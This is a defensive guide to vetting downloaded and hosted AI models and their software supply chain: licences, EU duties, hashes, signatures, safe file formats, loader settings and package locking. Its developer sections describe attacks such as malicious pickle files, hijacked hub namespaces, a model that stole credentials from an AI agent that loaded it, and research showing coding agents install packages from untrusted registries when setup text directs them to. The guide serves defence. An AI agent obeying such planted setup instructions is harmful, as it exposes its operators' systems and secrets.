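A publisher can be who it claims to be and still disclose very little about how it trained the model. In its July 2026 guide *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies to handle "open source" AI systems differently from other open-source software. It explained that the licences "do not require the level of transparency needed" to judge whether the software is trustworthy (quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*).

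For an ordinary open-source package, CISA has agencies consider the code, the community, the maintainers' conduct and the default configuration. An open-weight model could do well on all four even if its publisher keeps secret the training data, where an attacker might have planted a backdoor.

CISA advises agencies to verify that an AI system's key components, including training data, are open to view before classing it as open source for risk management (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). If the information is missing, agencies should treat the system as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly (Help Net Security, *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*).

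CISA's advice offers one way to interpret the University of Oxford's approval question about training data. A team can still consider a model whose training data is missing, but it cannot count the model's openness in its favour and has to add controls. A note of what is missing may be enough for a low-tier use. For a high-tier use, the security lead could require either a publisher that discloses its data or a written exception that lists the extra tests and access limits.

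The advice is of limited use for choosing between models, because non-disclosure is so common that most candidates may land in the same stricter class. Disclosure also doesn't mean that anyone has checked the data, since no product team can read trillions of words. The advice is mainly useful for stopping people from treating "it's open source" as an answer to a security question. Æva Black, who once led CISA's work on open-source security, praised the guide and singled out its advice on putting unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks. In an earlier CISA post, Cable and Black had stressed that AI developers could learn a lot from existing work on securing software.

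### Reading the licence

Open-source software licences generally give broad permission to use, modify and pass on the software, as JD Supra's *Recent Inquiry from Senate Intelligence Committee Chair Puts Spotlight on Security Concerns* notes. Many model licences are narrower, even when the publisher calls the model open. The product team should look for these limits:

- **Commercial use.** Models in one family can have different terms. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its three-billion-parameter version came with a research licence that excludes commercial use.
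- **Who may use it, and where.** Meta's Llama 4 licence withholds rights to the multimodal models from companies based in the EU, although people there may use products that others build on them. Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models need separate permission.
- **Duties to users.** Llama's licences require companies that distribute the model or a product containing it to display "Built with Llama".
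- **Changes and outputs.** A licence may set conditions for fine-tuned copies, or for using the model's answers to train another model.

A modified model usually remains subject to the base model's licence. A volunteer who uploads a quantised copy chooses the licence label on its page and may choose wrongly, so the product team has to read the terms from the original publisher. The team should save a copy of the terms and send it to the lawyer with the date and the written description of the use. Publishers sometimes change the terms for later versions, and the saved copy shows which terms applied.

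### When EU law adds duties

In the EU, what a company does with a model can change its legal role. The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", broadly the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that only uses a system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. A retailer that builds an assistant on another company's model and offers it under its own brand is usually the provider of the assistant, while the original developer remains the provider of the model.

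A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. High-risk systems include software for recruitment and credit scoring. If the retailer's staff started using their email assistant to rank job applicants, the retailer could become a provider even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

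Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the indicative threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few product teams will approach this threshold. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would be roughly five trillion tokens of further training, and a fine-tuning run on 100 million tokens of customer emails is one fifty-thousandth of that. A company that exceeds the threshold has a provider's duties only for its modification.

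Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. The original text also set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The lawyer should take the date for high-risk systems from the current consolidated text and record the day of the check, because older summaries may be out of date.

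The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not weaken the product's security. They must also list at least the product's top-level software dependencies in a bill of materials, and report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains it. A team that ships a downloaded model inside such a product would be wise to treat the model as a component, and to avoid copies uploaded by anonymous volunteers, since there may be nobody to receive a vulnerability report.

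Since 11 September 2026, the Act as adopted has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. A product designed now may still be on sale then, so its suppliers' details are worth collecting at the start.

### Questions for the vendor of a hosted model

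In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk*, Philip Dawson of Armilla AI said that many companies conduct no tailored assessment of the AI products they buy because they lack the resources, the expertise or a policy that requires one.

An adequate answer is specific enough that someone could later discover if it was false. It gives a version, a date or a number, and it appears in a document that binds the vendor.

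| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model will answer our requests, and who trained it? | Exact name and version, the original developer, and proof of authorisation if the vendor is a reseller | "A leading model" |
| What happens to our prompts and the model's replies? | Retention period, who can read them, where the vendor stores them, and a contractual bar on training with them | "We take privacy seriously" |
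| What can you change without telling us? | A list covering weights, filters and routing, with a notice period for each | "We continually improve the service" |
| How did you test this version? | A dated report that names the version, the methods and the failures | A benchmark score for an earlier version |
| When will you tell us about a security incident? | A deadline in hours and a named contact | "Promptly" |
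| What happens when you retire the model? | Minimum notice, and a period in which old and new versions both run | A promise that the next model will be better |
| What other software and suppliers does the service depend on? | A bill of materials and a current list of subcontractors | "That is confidential", with no offer to show it under a confidentiality agreement |

The last question is an ordinary one for software buyers. CISA, the US National Security Agency and 19 international partners have published a joint guide for buyers and producers on the value of bills of materials. The guide announced in the Center for Internet Security's *CIS and SAFECode Release Secure by Design v1.1* (2026) can help a team assess how a vendor develops software, and it now covers AI in more depth.

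Large vendors rarely rewrite their contracts for a small customer, but their published terms can be adequate if they are specific and the vendor must give notice before changing them. If a vendor's answer stays vague, the product manager can limit the model to lower-risk uses. For example, a vendor that won't state how long it keeps prompts might be acceptable for sorting published reviews, but it should not receive customers' emails.

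### The product checklist

The product manager fills in the first six rows before anyone downloads a model or signs a contract. The role table lists the owners and approvers.

| Item | Required evidence | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for? | A description of the users, inputs, outputs and what happens to the outputs | Two readers could understand the use differently |
| Why won't an approved model do? | Results from the approved model on real examples | Nobody has tried it, or it met the need |
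| What data will it see? | A list of data types, including what the application adds | The list omits a source, or nobody has permission to use the data |
| What can it change? | A list of actions, marking those that need a person's approval | The model can take an action that is not on the list |
| What happens if it fails? | The worst plausible failure, who would notice, and a fallback | No one could detect the failure, or no fallback exists |
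| Which risk tier applies? | The tier and the answer that decided it | The use has changed since the product manager set the tier |
| Is the publisher genuine? | A saved link from the publisher's own website to the hub account, with notes on the account's history | The only evidence is the hub page itself or its popularity |
| What is the model built from? | The base model, who changed it and how, and what the publisher discloses about training data | The base model is unknown, or training data is undisclosed and no one has approved extra controls |
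| Does the licence allow this use? | Saved licence texts for the model and its base, with a lawyer's written answer | Either licence forbids the use, or the lawyer reviewed a different use |
| Which EU duties apply? | A dated legal note on the company's role, the laws that apply and their start dates | No one has determined the company's role, or a duty has no owner |
| Has the vendor answered? (hosted models) | Answers to all seven questions, each with the document that binds the vendor | A vague answer concerns data or actions that the use depends on |

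## Developer checks on the model file and how it is loaded

The product manager gives the developer an approved use, a model name and a publisher. The developer selects one fixed set of files for that model, checks where they came from, and loads them with settings that minimize the ways a malicious file could do harm. These steps apply only to downloaded weights.

### Why a name is not an identity

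A model name on Hugging Face has two parts, an account and a model, as in openai/privacy-filter. The name only identifies where the model is hosted, and both the account's owner and the model's files can change without the name changing.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes Unit 42's finding that attackers can re-register abandoned account names. If the models disappeared with the account, software that requests them gets an error, so the developer at least learns that something is wrong.

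Transferred models are the more dangerous case. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old model names to the new ones, so existing code keeps working and nobody updates it. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name, the redirect stops working and that code starts downloading the attacker's files.

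Saraf and Balassiano found that two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each platform, they registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own server, and deployed it through the platform. Both times they gained access to the environment that ran the model. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. A listing in a cloud vendor's catalogue is therefore weak evidence of who owns a model, because the vendor may itself fetch the model from the hub by name.

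The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that used names an attacker could claim. Some of the names were in places developers rarely review, such as default settings, comments and example notebooks. A developer should search the whole codebase, including code copied from elsewhere, for model names.

The developer requests the model from the hub by name and notes whether the hub redirects to another account. If it does, the product manager needs to vet the new owner, and the code should use the new name.

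### Pinning the commit

Each Hugging Face model is stored in a Git repository, which keeps a history of saved states called commits. Git computes an identifier for each commit from its contents and history. The loader uses the newest commit unless the developer specifies one with the `revision` setting.

The developer should request the model by its full commit identifier. A branch such as "main" points to a new commit after every upload, and the owner can also move a tag such as "v1.0" to a different commit. The full identifier also protects against an attacker who recreates a deleted repository under the same name, because the new repository won't contain the approved commit and the request will fail.

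Some models take their custom code from a second repository. Pinning the model does not pin that code, which Transformers handles through a separate setting, `code_revision`. The developer records the revision identifiers for both the model and the code.

Pinning a model to a specific commit keeps out the publisher's later corrections, and it doesn't make a bad commit safe. The inventory entry therefore needs a date for reviewing newer commits, and any new commit goes through the same checks as the first.

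### Downloading the files and comparing hashes

The developer downloads the pinned commit into a quarantine folder that no application reads, using a tool that only copies files. A loading library is unsuitable because it may download and run a file in the same operation.

A script then lists each file with its size and SHA-256 hash. Developers can often spot unexpected files from this list before opening any of them. For example, a repository that should hold only weights and settings may also contain Python files or an unexplained archive.

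Hugging Face displays hashes for large files, but it calculates them from the files it holds, so developers cannot use them to detect a change made on the hub itself. Anyone who uploads a new file through the publisher's account also changes the displayed hash, and an intruder inside the hub's systems might be able to change both the file and its hash.

In July 2026, intruders breached part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on its site). The company also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. This is reassuring, but it is Hugging Face's account of its own systems. A team that recorded file hashes before July can download the same commits again and compare the hashes to check whether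 the files have changed.

An independent hash has to reach the developer by a different route from the model file. The publisher might post it on its own website, or another organisation might have recorded it months earlier. Many models have no such hash, so the developer records the hashes of the first download, which will reveal changes made after that download but not before it. The evidence should state where each comparison hash came from, because "hash matched" could refer to a hash from any of these sources.

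### Verifying a signature

A signature can supply the independent evidence that a hub's hash lacks. In the OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, the publisher signs the list of files and hashes, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls a manifest. The signature and manifest come in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, designed its signing tool to work with models of any format and size. Verification takes three steps:

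1. The developer finds out from the publisher's own website which key or account should have signed. The model's hub page is not good enough, because an impostor can put its own name there.
2. The developer runs the tool, which checks the signature on the manifest against that key or account.
3. The tool hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest.

Publishers can sign with a private key they guard themselves or with Sigstore, a free service that avoids long-lived keys. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account, and the service links a short-lived key to that account and records the event in a public log. To verify the signature, the developer must supply the expected account and the company that runs the login, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. An attacker who hijacks the publisher's account can produce a signature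 that passes. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* advises publishers to watch the public log for signatures they did not make, though this may reveal the attack only after customers have downloaded the model.

**How widely publishers sign.** Hugging Face earlier let publishers sign with GPG, an older system in which they manage their own keys. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that few used it, probably because managing keys took work and signing slowed uploads.

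OMS is newer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the tool in April 2025, and the specification followed in June. HiddenLayer then reported that two large catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, were adopting OMS. NVIDIA already signs every model it publishes in NGC, but according to its *Model Signature Verification*, its packaged model server, NIM, automatically checks only the hashes of downloaded files.

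A developer can therefore expect a signature on a model from NGC, but may well find none on a model from Hugging Face. Unsigned models are too common for a missing signature to block every release. The developer records that the signature is missing, and for a high-tier use the security lead decides whether other evidence of origin is good enough. A signature that fails verification is much more serious, because either the files have changed or someone else signed them.

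### Choosing the file format

The publisher may offer the same weights in several formats, and the choice determines what can happen when a program opens the file.

**Pickle** is Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include function calls. Legitimate model files use these calls to rebuild tables of weights. An attacker can instead insert a call that starts a program, and Python will run it while opening the file, before the developer has a model to test. Rapid7 found attackers on Hugging Face using pickle-based model files to install remote-control programs.

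Developers may not recognize the danger from the file's name, because PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also uses pickle inside files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports on an early search of Hugging Face by the security firm JFrog, in which 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras. About a fifth opened a connection that could give an outsider control of the machine. Many of the flagged models may have come from security researchers, so the figures are better evidence of what such files can do than of how often criminals use them.

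**PyTorch's weights-only mode** opens the same files but allows only a short list of operations needed to rebuild weights. It has been the default since version 2.6. Researchers have bypassed it in older versions, so an old copy of PyTorch is unsafe even with this mode on.

**Safetensors** avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file begins with a list of the tables of numbers it contains, with their sizes and positions, followed by the numbers. The format doesn't protect against malicious code in other files in the repository, so a model with safetensors weights can still come with harmful Python code.

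**ONNX** stores the weights together with a graph of the calculations that use them. A separate program called a runtime performs those calculations using its own built-in operations. Some models also need custom operations, which come as compiled code in a separate library. Large ONNX models may keep their weights in other files, and the developer has to hash those too.

**Keras** files describe the model's layers and hold their weights. Lambda layers can contain Python code. The current loader blocks them unless the developer turns off safe mode, but some versions ignored safe mode for files in the older .h5 format.

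**GGUF** stores the weights, tokeniser and chat template in one file. Opening the file does not run Python code, but the chat template runs on every request. The file can also hold data after the weights, as in the campaign Düzgün described.

| Format | What the file may contain | What can still run | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, opened without limits | Weights, other Python objects and instructions to call functions | Any program the user could run | Everything, starting with whether the team needs this file at all |
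| Pickle, opened in weights-only mode | The same | Only permitted operations, unless the mode has a flaw | PyTorch version, and any additions to the permitted list |
| Safetensors | Tables of numbers and short descriptions | Nothing from the file itself | Configuration, tokeniser and Python files in the same repository |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of calculations | The runtime's operations, and any custom library the team installs | Runtime version, custom operations and separate weight files |
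| Keras | Weights, layer descriptions and sometimes Python code | Lambda layers if safe mode is off or doesn't apply | Keras version, Lambda layers and custom layers |
| GGUF | Weights, tokeniser, settings and a chat template | The chat template, on every request | Template text, data after the weights and runtime version |

Safetensors is usually the best choice for a model that runs in Transformers or PyTorch. A team that needs GGUF to fit a model on smaller hardware also has to read the template. The weights can contain a backdoor in any format.

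### Loading with restrictive settings

A repository may contain both a safetensors file and a pickle file, and the loader may choose between them without telling the developer. Writing the settings into the code removes that uncertainty and gives the approver something to check. In Transformers and PyTorch, the main ones are:

- `use_safetensors=True`, with a pinned commit, makes Transformers stop with an error if there is no safetensors file, where it might otherwise fall back on a pickle.
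- `weights_only=True` turns on PyTorch's restricted mode even in versions where it is not the default.
- `trust_remote_code=False` refuses custom Python code from the repository.
- `local_files_only=True` makes the loader use files already on the machine.

The third setting needs the most thought, because some models do not work without custom code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains how the safeguard should work in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library reads the model's configuration first. If the configuration calls for custom code, the library stops, names the file and asks the user to inspect it. Nothing from that file should run until the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true.

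The setting allows all the model's custom code to run, and the library does not check whether the developer has read it. The developer must read every Python file the model uses, including any files those import. The main warning signs are code that opens network connections, starts other programs, reads passwords or environment variables, or decodes hidden text. Code that defines a model's architecture rarely needs to do any of these things. If nobody on the team can follow the code, the developer should leave the setting off and choose another model.

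Once the code passes review, the team can copy it into its own codebase and load the weights from there. The setting can then stay off in production, and any later change to the code goes through the team's normal review.

### The November 2026 credential stealers

The restrictive settings would have stopped the fake Llama model that JFrog reported in November in a post called *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup, the fake model's configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, which ran before the loader read any weights if the user had enabled custom code. The attacker also put the same program in two pickle files and included a chat template that tried to run code.

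The program collected environment variables, where many teams keep passwords, and the token that gives a container access to the cluster it runs in. It then sent them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allows traffic to Hugging Face would have let this through. The AI agent that had built the model was the first to be affected. It ran a test 14 seconds after the model was uploaded and published its own keys and database password.

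The account's second malicious model contained no weights, so Hugging Face had no pickle file to scan and showed no warning. The lack of a warning on the hub's page is therefore poor evidence that custom code is safe.

Each attack route had a simple defence. Leaving custom code disabled blocked the Python files, and PyTorch 2.6 or later blocked the pickle files by default. Transformers blocked attacks through chat templates by running the templates in a restricted environment, but some other model servers run them without this restriction.

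### When the safeguard itself fails

Two sets of flaws disclosed in 2026 allowed malicious code to run even though the developer had refused it.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x of the Transformers library. An attacker who added one field to a model's configuration could make the library download and run a package from another repository. The user saw no warning, and the model then loaded normally. The flaw affected only machines that had the optional "kernels" package, which speeds up models on graphics cards.

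Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, within ten days of Pluto Security's report, but the release notes mentioned only "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine changes. The public vulnerability database, which many scanning tools rely on, had no entry until 24 May, so a team that waited for an alert would have stayed exposed for 81 days. News coverage followed in June, including *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026).

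Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the roughly six months before the fix. Far fewer machines were at risk, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly and the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. The slow upgrade is more worrying, since vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix.

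In July, Zaban and Shani published their findings on flaws in Diffusers. The library checked for custom code before loading the model, but the two steps did not always cover the same thing. A file with a particular name escaped the check but still ran.

A second flaw depended on timing. The library fetched the configuration, checked it and then fetched the remaining files in a separate request. Without a pinned commit, each request fetched the newest version. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could run code on the user's machine. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, and the attack failed if the files were already on the machine. An attacker with a popular repository could still catch some users by repeatedly making the change and quickly reversing it.

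Another researcher reported three related flaws involving custom code from a second repository or a model stored on the user's own machine. When the model was stored locally, the library skipped the check, so an internal copy of a model could run custom code without the permission it would have needed if loaded from the hub.

Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all five. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) dates it to 1 May. The fix was available almost three months before the detailed account was published.

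Zaban and Shani also found a timing problem in Transformers that affects users who have already allowed custom code. In some cases, the library could fetch a newer version of the code than the one the user had approved. It printed a warning but ran the code anyway.

| Problem | Would turning off custom code have stopped it? | Would pinning a reviewed commit have helped? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
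| Transformers configuration flaw | No | Only if the reviewer understood the added field | Transformers 5.3.0 or later |
| Diffusers file-name flaw | No | Only if the reviewer noticed the file | Diffusers 0.38.0 or later |
| Diffusers timing flaw | No | Yes | Diffusers 0.38.0 or later |
| Diffusers local-copy flaws | No | Only if the reviewer read all the custom code | Diffusers 0.38.0 or later |
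| Transformers timing problem | Yes | Yes | Pin the code as well as the model |
| November credential stealers | Yes, for the Python files | Only if the reviewer read the code | Leave custom code off and use a current PyTorch |

The developer needs to use good settings and keep the loading library up to date. Upgrading once is not enough, because a team that moved to Transformers 5.3.0 in March would still have the separate flaw that CERT/CC reported in versions up to 5.16.1. The developer should record the loader's version next to the model's commit, read the release notes for security fixes and upgrade on a regular schedule.

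Even an up-to-date library may have an unreported flaw, so Pluto Security recommends loading models in a container with no passwords and no outgoing network access, whatever the settings. The first load should take place in the security team's sandbox.

### Copying the approved files to an internal store

After the security team approves the files, the developer copies them to a store that the organisation controls, and production systems load the model from there. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this for sensitive and production systems because later changes on the hub cannot reach the application. The model also remains available if its publisher deletes it.

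The store should contain only the files the application needs. If the team uses safetensors, it can leave out the pickle files and unused Python code. A signature check may fail once files are missing, so the developer first verifies the signature on the complete download. The developer then hashes the remaining files, and the loading script checks them against those hashes each time the service starts.

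Only the release process should be able to write to the store. If a production server could change the files, someone who broke into the server could replace the model for every other system that uses it.

The path of a local copy can also cause the wrong model to load. A path such as "checkpoints/some-model" has the same two-part form as a Hugging Face model name, so if the folder is missing, the loader may look for an account called "checkpoints" on Hugging Face. The security firm Checkmarx calls this "model confusion" and registered several account names that attackers could have used this way. Setting `local_files_only=True` prevents this.

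Ideally, production servers cannot reach the hub. If they must download from it, the security team can block uploads, which would have stopped the November credential stealer from sending passwords through Hugging Face.

### When only a pickle file exists

Some older and specialised models are available only as pickle files. The developer first looks for a safetensors version from the same publisher, perhaps in a later commit. If a volunteer made the conversion, the product manager would have to vet the volunteer as a second publisher. If the original publisher offers no safetensors version, the product manager considers whether another model would meet the need.

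If the team still wants the model, the developer can convert it:

1. The security engineer approves the exception in writing and provides a temporary sandbox without network access or passwords.
2. The developer opens the file there with a current version of PyTorch in weights-only mode.
3. If PyTorch refuses the file, the developer stops and gives the error to the security engineer. Some honest files contain extra objects, such as old training settings, and the engineer may permit one named object after examining it. Nobody turns the mode off.
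4. The developer saves the weights as safetensors, opens the new file and checks that every table of numbers matches the original.
5. Only the new file leaves the sandbox, which the security engineer then deletes.
6. The developer records the hashes of both files and the version of every tool used.

Converting the model file in-house is safer than using an online converter. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reports that researchers at HiddenLayer found a way to hijack models by abusing Hugging Face's conversion service. The publisher's signature will not cover the converted file, and conversion preserves any backdoor in the weights. The team has to run its behaviour tests on the new file.

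Weights-only mode does not help with pickle files that hold whole Python objects, such as many models made with scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning. The team should ask the publisher for an ONNX version or choose another model. Running such a file permanently in a sandbox is a last resort, because code in the file would still have access to whatever data the application sends it.

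### The developer checklist for the model

The developer completes these items for each downloaded model and repeats them for every new commit.

| Item | Required evidence | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|
| Which repository is it? | Full account and model name, and the result of the redirect check | The name leads to an account that the product manager has not vetted |
| Which commit is it? | Full commit identifiers for the model and any separate code | The settings use a branch, a tag or no version |
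| Are the files intact? | List of files with sizes and hashes, and the source of each comparison hash | A hash differs, or nobody can explain a file |
| Did the publisher sign them? | Expected signer, where the team learned this, and the tool's output, or a note that no signature exists | Verification fails, or a high-tier model has no signature and the security lead has not accepted other evidence |
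| Which formats are present? | Format of every file and the one the application will load | The application would load a pickle without an approved exception |
| Is there custom code? | List of Python files, the reviewer's name and the commit reviewed | The model needs code that nobody has read or understood |
| Is the loader current? | Versions of the loading libraries, and the date someone last checked for security fixes | A known flaw affects the installed version |
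| Are the settings restrictive? | The loading code, and a test showing that it refuses a pickle file and custom code | A restriction is off without a written reason |
| Does production use the approved copy? | Location in the internal store, and the hash check from the latest start | The service can load files from the hub or from an unapproved folder |
| Is there only a pickle? | Written exception, conversion record, and hashes of the old and new files | Weights-only mode refuses the file and the security engineer has not cleared the cause |

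## Developer checks on packages, containers and inventories

A developer with an approved model file in the internal store still needs software to run it. A loading library such as Transformers brings in other packages, which bring in more, and malicious code in any of them has the same access as the library. The inference server, which passes users' requests to the model, stays connected to a network. A container image adds an operating system and any other files its builder left in it. Example notebooks often begin with install commands that people copy without much thought.

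Tool connectors let a model search files or send email, and many store a password for the system they connect to. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connectors, lets third parties add tools to any compatible agent.

Teams that call a hosted model need these checks too. Their applications often use packages such as LiteLLM, which sends requests to many vendors' models through one interface.

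### Confirming that it is the right package

PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI leaves users to decide which ones to trust.

The best source for a package's name is its project's documentation. The developer then opens the registry page and checks that the maintainers and source repository match the project's, and that the first release is about as old as the project. Some releases also have an attestation, a signed record of the repository and build process that produced the file.

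Install instructions from anyone else are weaker evidence, even if they come from a respected company. Hugging Face's command-line tool was long called `huggingface-cli`, but the package that contains it is `huggingface_hub`. Language models generated instructions to install `huggingface-cli`, but no package had that name until a researcher named Lanyado registered a harmless one. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security firm Aikido. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

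### Package names that coding models invent

An attacker could have done the same with malware. In slopsquatting, someone registers a package name that language models tend to invent and waits for people to install it on a model's advice.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 16 models invented package names. The researchers took about half their coding tasks from Stack Overflow questions and generated the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The models wrote 576,000 Python and JavaScript samples. The researchers identified the packages each sample needed, partly by asking the model, and looked for them in registry lists from January 2024. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

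To exploit package names that a model invents, attackers need names that it will invent again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none in 39%.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names against the live registries in November. The newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The lowest of these rates was about the same as the lowest in the older test, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. Open-weight models changed more, since the one Churilov tested, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial models.

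All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five. Few people seem to be doing this so far. Real packages appeared under 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

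Churilov did not test small models, or agents that look up packages before answering. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) suggests that looking up names matters a great deal, though it concerns code repositories rather than packages. In its tests, an agent from the coding company Cursor gave the right repository in 93.4% of the runs where it searched the web first, and invented one in 99.1% of the runs where it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request, so a developer cannot assume that it did.

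Checking that a package exists misses many bad names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Coding agents were already trying to use `react-codeshift`, a blend of two real JavaScript package names, when Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered it in January 2026. If an attacker had registered it first, the package would have passed an existence check.

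Coding agents can also install packages from untrusted registries. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that agents did this almost every time when setup instructions directed them to, even though the same models recognised the attack when asked about it. A short security prompt, combined with a script that checked each package's name, source and version before installation, closed most of the gap between recognising the attack and avoiding it. A team that lets agents install packages should run a script like this before every installation, because an agent may not check on its own.

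### Locking versions with hashes

After confirming the package, the developer creates a lock file, which lists every package the application needs, including those that other packages require, with an exact version and the hash of each permitted file. Commands such as `uv lock`, `pip-compile --generate-hashes` and the experimental `pip lock` produce one. `pip freeze` is not a substitute because it records versions without hashes.

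Here are two lines from such a list, with the hashes shortened:

```
litellm==1.82.6  --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e…
httpx==0.28.1    --hash=sha256:d909fcccc110f8c7…
```

The developer asked only for LiteLLM, and the tool added httpx because LiteLLM needs it. Suppose an attacker breaks into the server that supplies these packages and replaces the LiteLLM file without changing its version number. If the list contained only version numbers, pip would install the new file. Because the list also includes the original file's hash, pip detects the mismatch and stops before installing anything.

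Until July 2026, attackers with a stolen publishing key could have tried a similar attack on PyPI itself by adding a new file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Its maintainers know of nobody who used this method. The hash still protects developers who use newer releases.

A lock file does not show whether a package was safe when its hash was recorded. At 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026, the newest version of LiteLLM was 1.82.8, which contained malware. If a developer had created a lock file then, it would have recorded the malicious file's hash, and every later build would have accepted that file because the hash matched. An internal server that had kept a copy could have kept supplying it after PyPI removed the release.

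### Using an internal mirror and delaying new releases

An internal mirror is the organisation's own server for approved packages. If build machines can install only from the mirror, trying to install a package with an invented name produces an error. The mirror also prevents dependency confusion, in which an attacker publicly releases a package with the same name as one of the organisation's private packages and the installer fetches the public one.

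The mirror has to be the only package source. If a developer adds it to pip as an extra source beside PyPI, pip checks both and normally installs the highest version number, so an attacker can upload a malicious package to PyPI with a higher number. A firewall rule that blocks public registries is safer than a configuration setting, because a project's setup instructions can name a different source. When a release turns out to be malicious, the security team also deletes it from the mirror.

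Developers should wait a few days before installing new releases, so that researchers have time to find malware. This waiting period is often called a cooldown. In uv, a Python installer, the setting `exclude-newer = "P3D"` excludes releases less than three days old. The equivalent in pip is `uploaded-prior-to`, and npm, the main installer for JavaScript, added `min-release-age` in February 2026.

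The delay is most useful when a developer creates or updates a lock file, because that is when new code enters the project. William Woodruff, a security engineer whose argument Willison summarises, thinks delays would stop most of the large attacks on popular packages, though malware that goes undetected for a week would still get through.

A delay also holds back security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security updates by default, but only if an advisory has been published. The March fix to Transformers was missing from the public vulnerability database for weeks. A developer who finds such a fix in the release notes can install that exact version with the delay set to zero for that installation only.

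### What happened to LiteLLM and Ultralytics

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded one of LiteLLM's modules. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so having the package installed was enough to run the malware. FutureSearch (2026) found this file and was the first to report the attack to PyPI. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

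LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI runs the registry. Teams should search their records over an even wider window. LiteLLM tells users to check any installation from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC that day.

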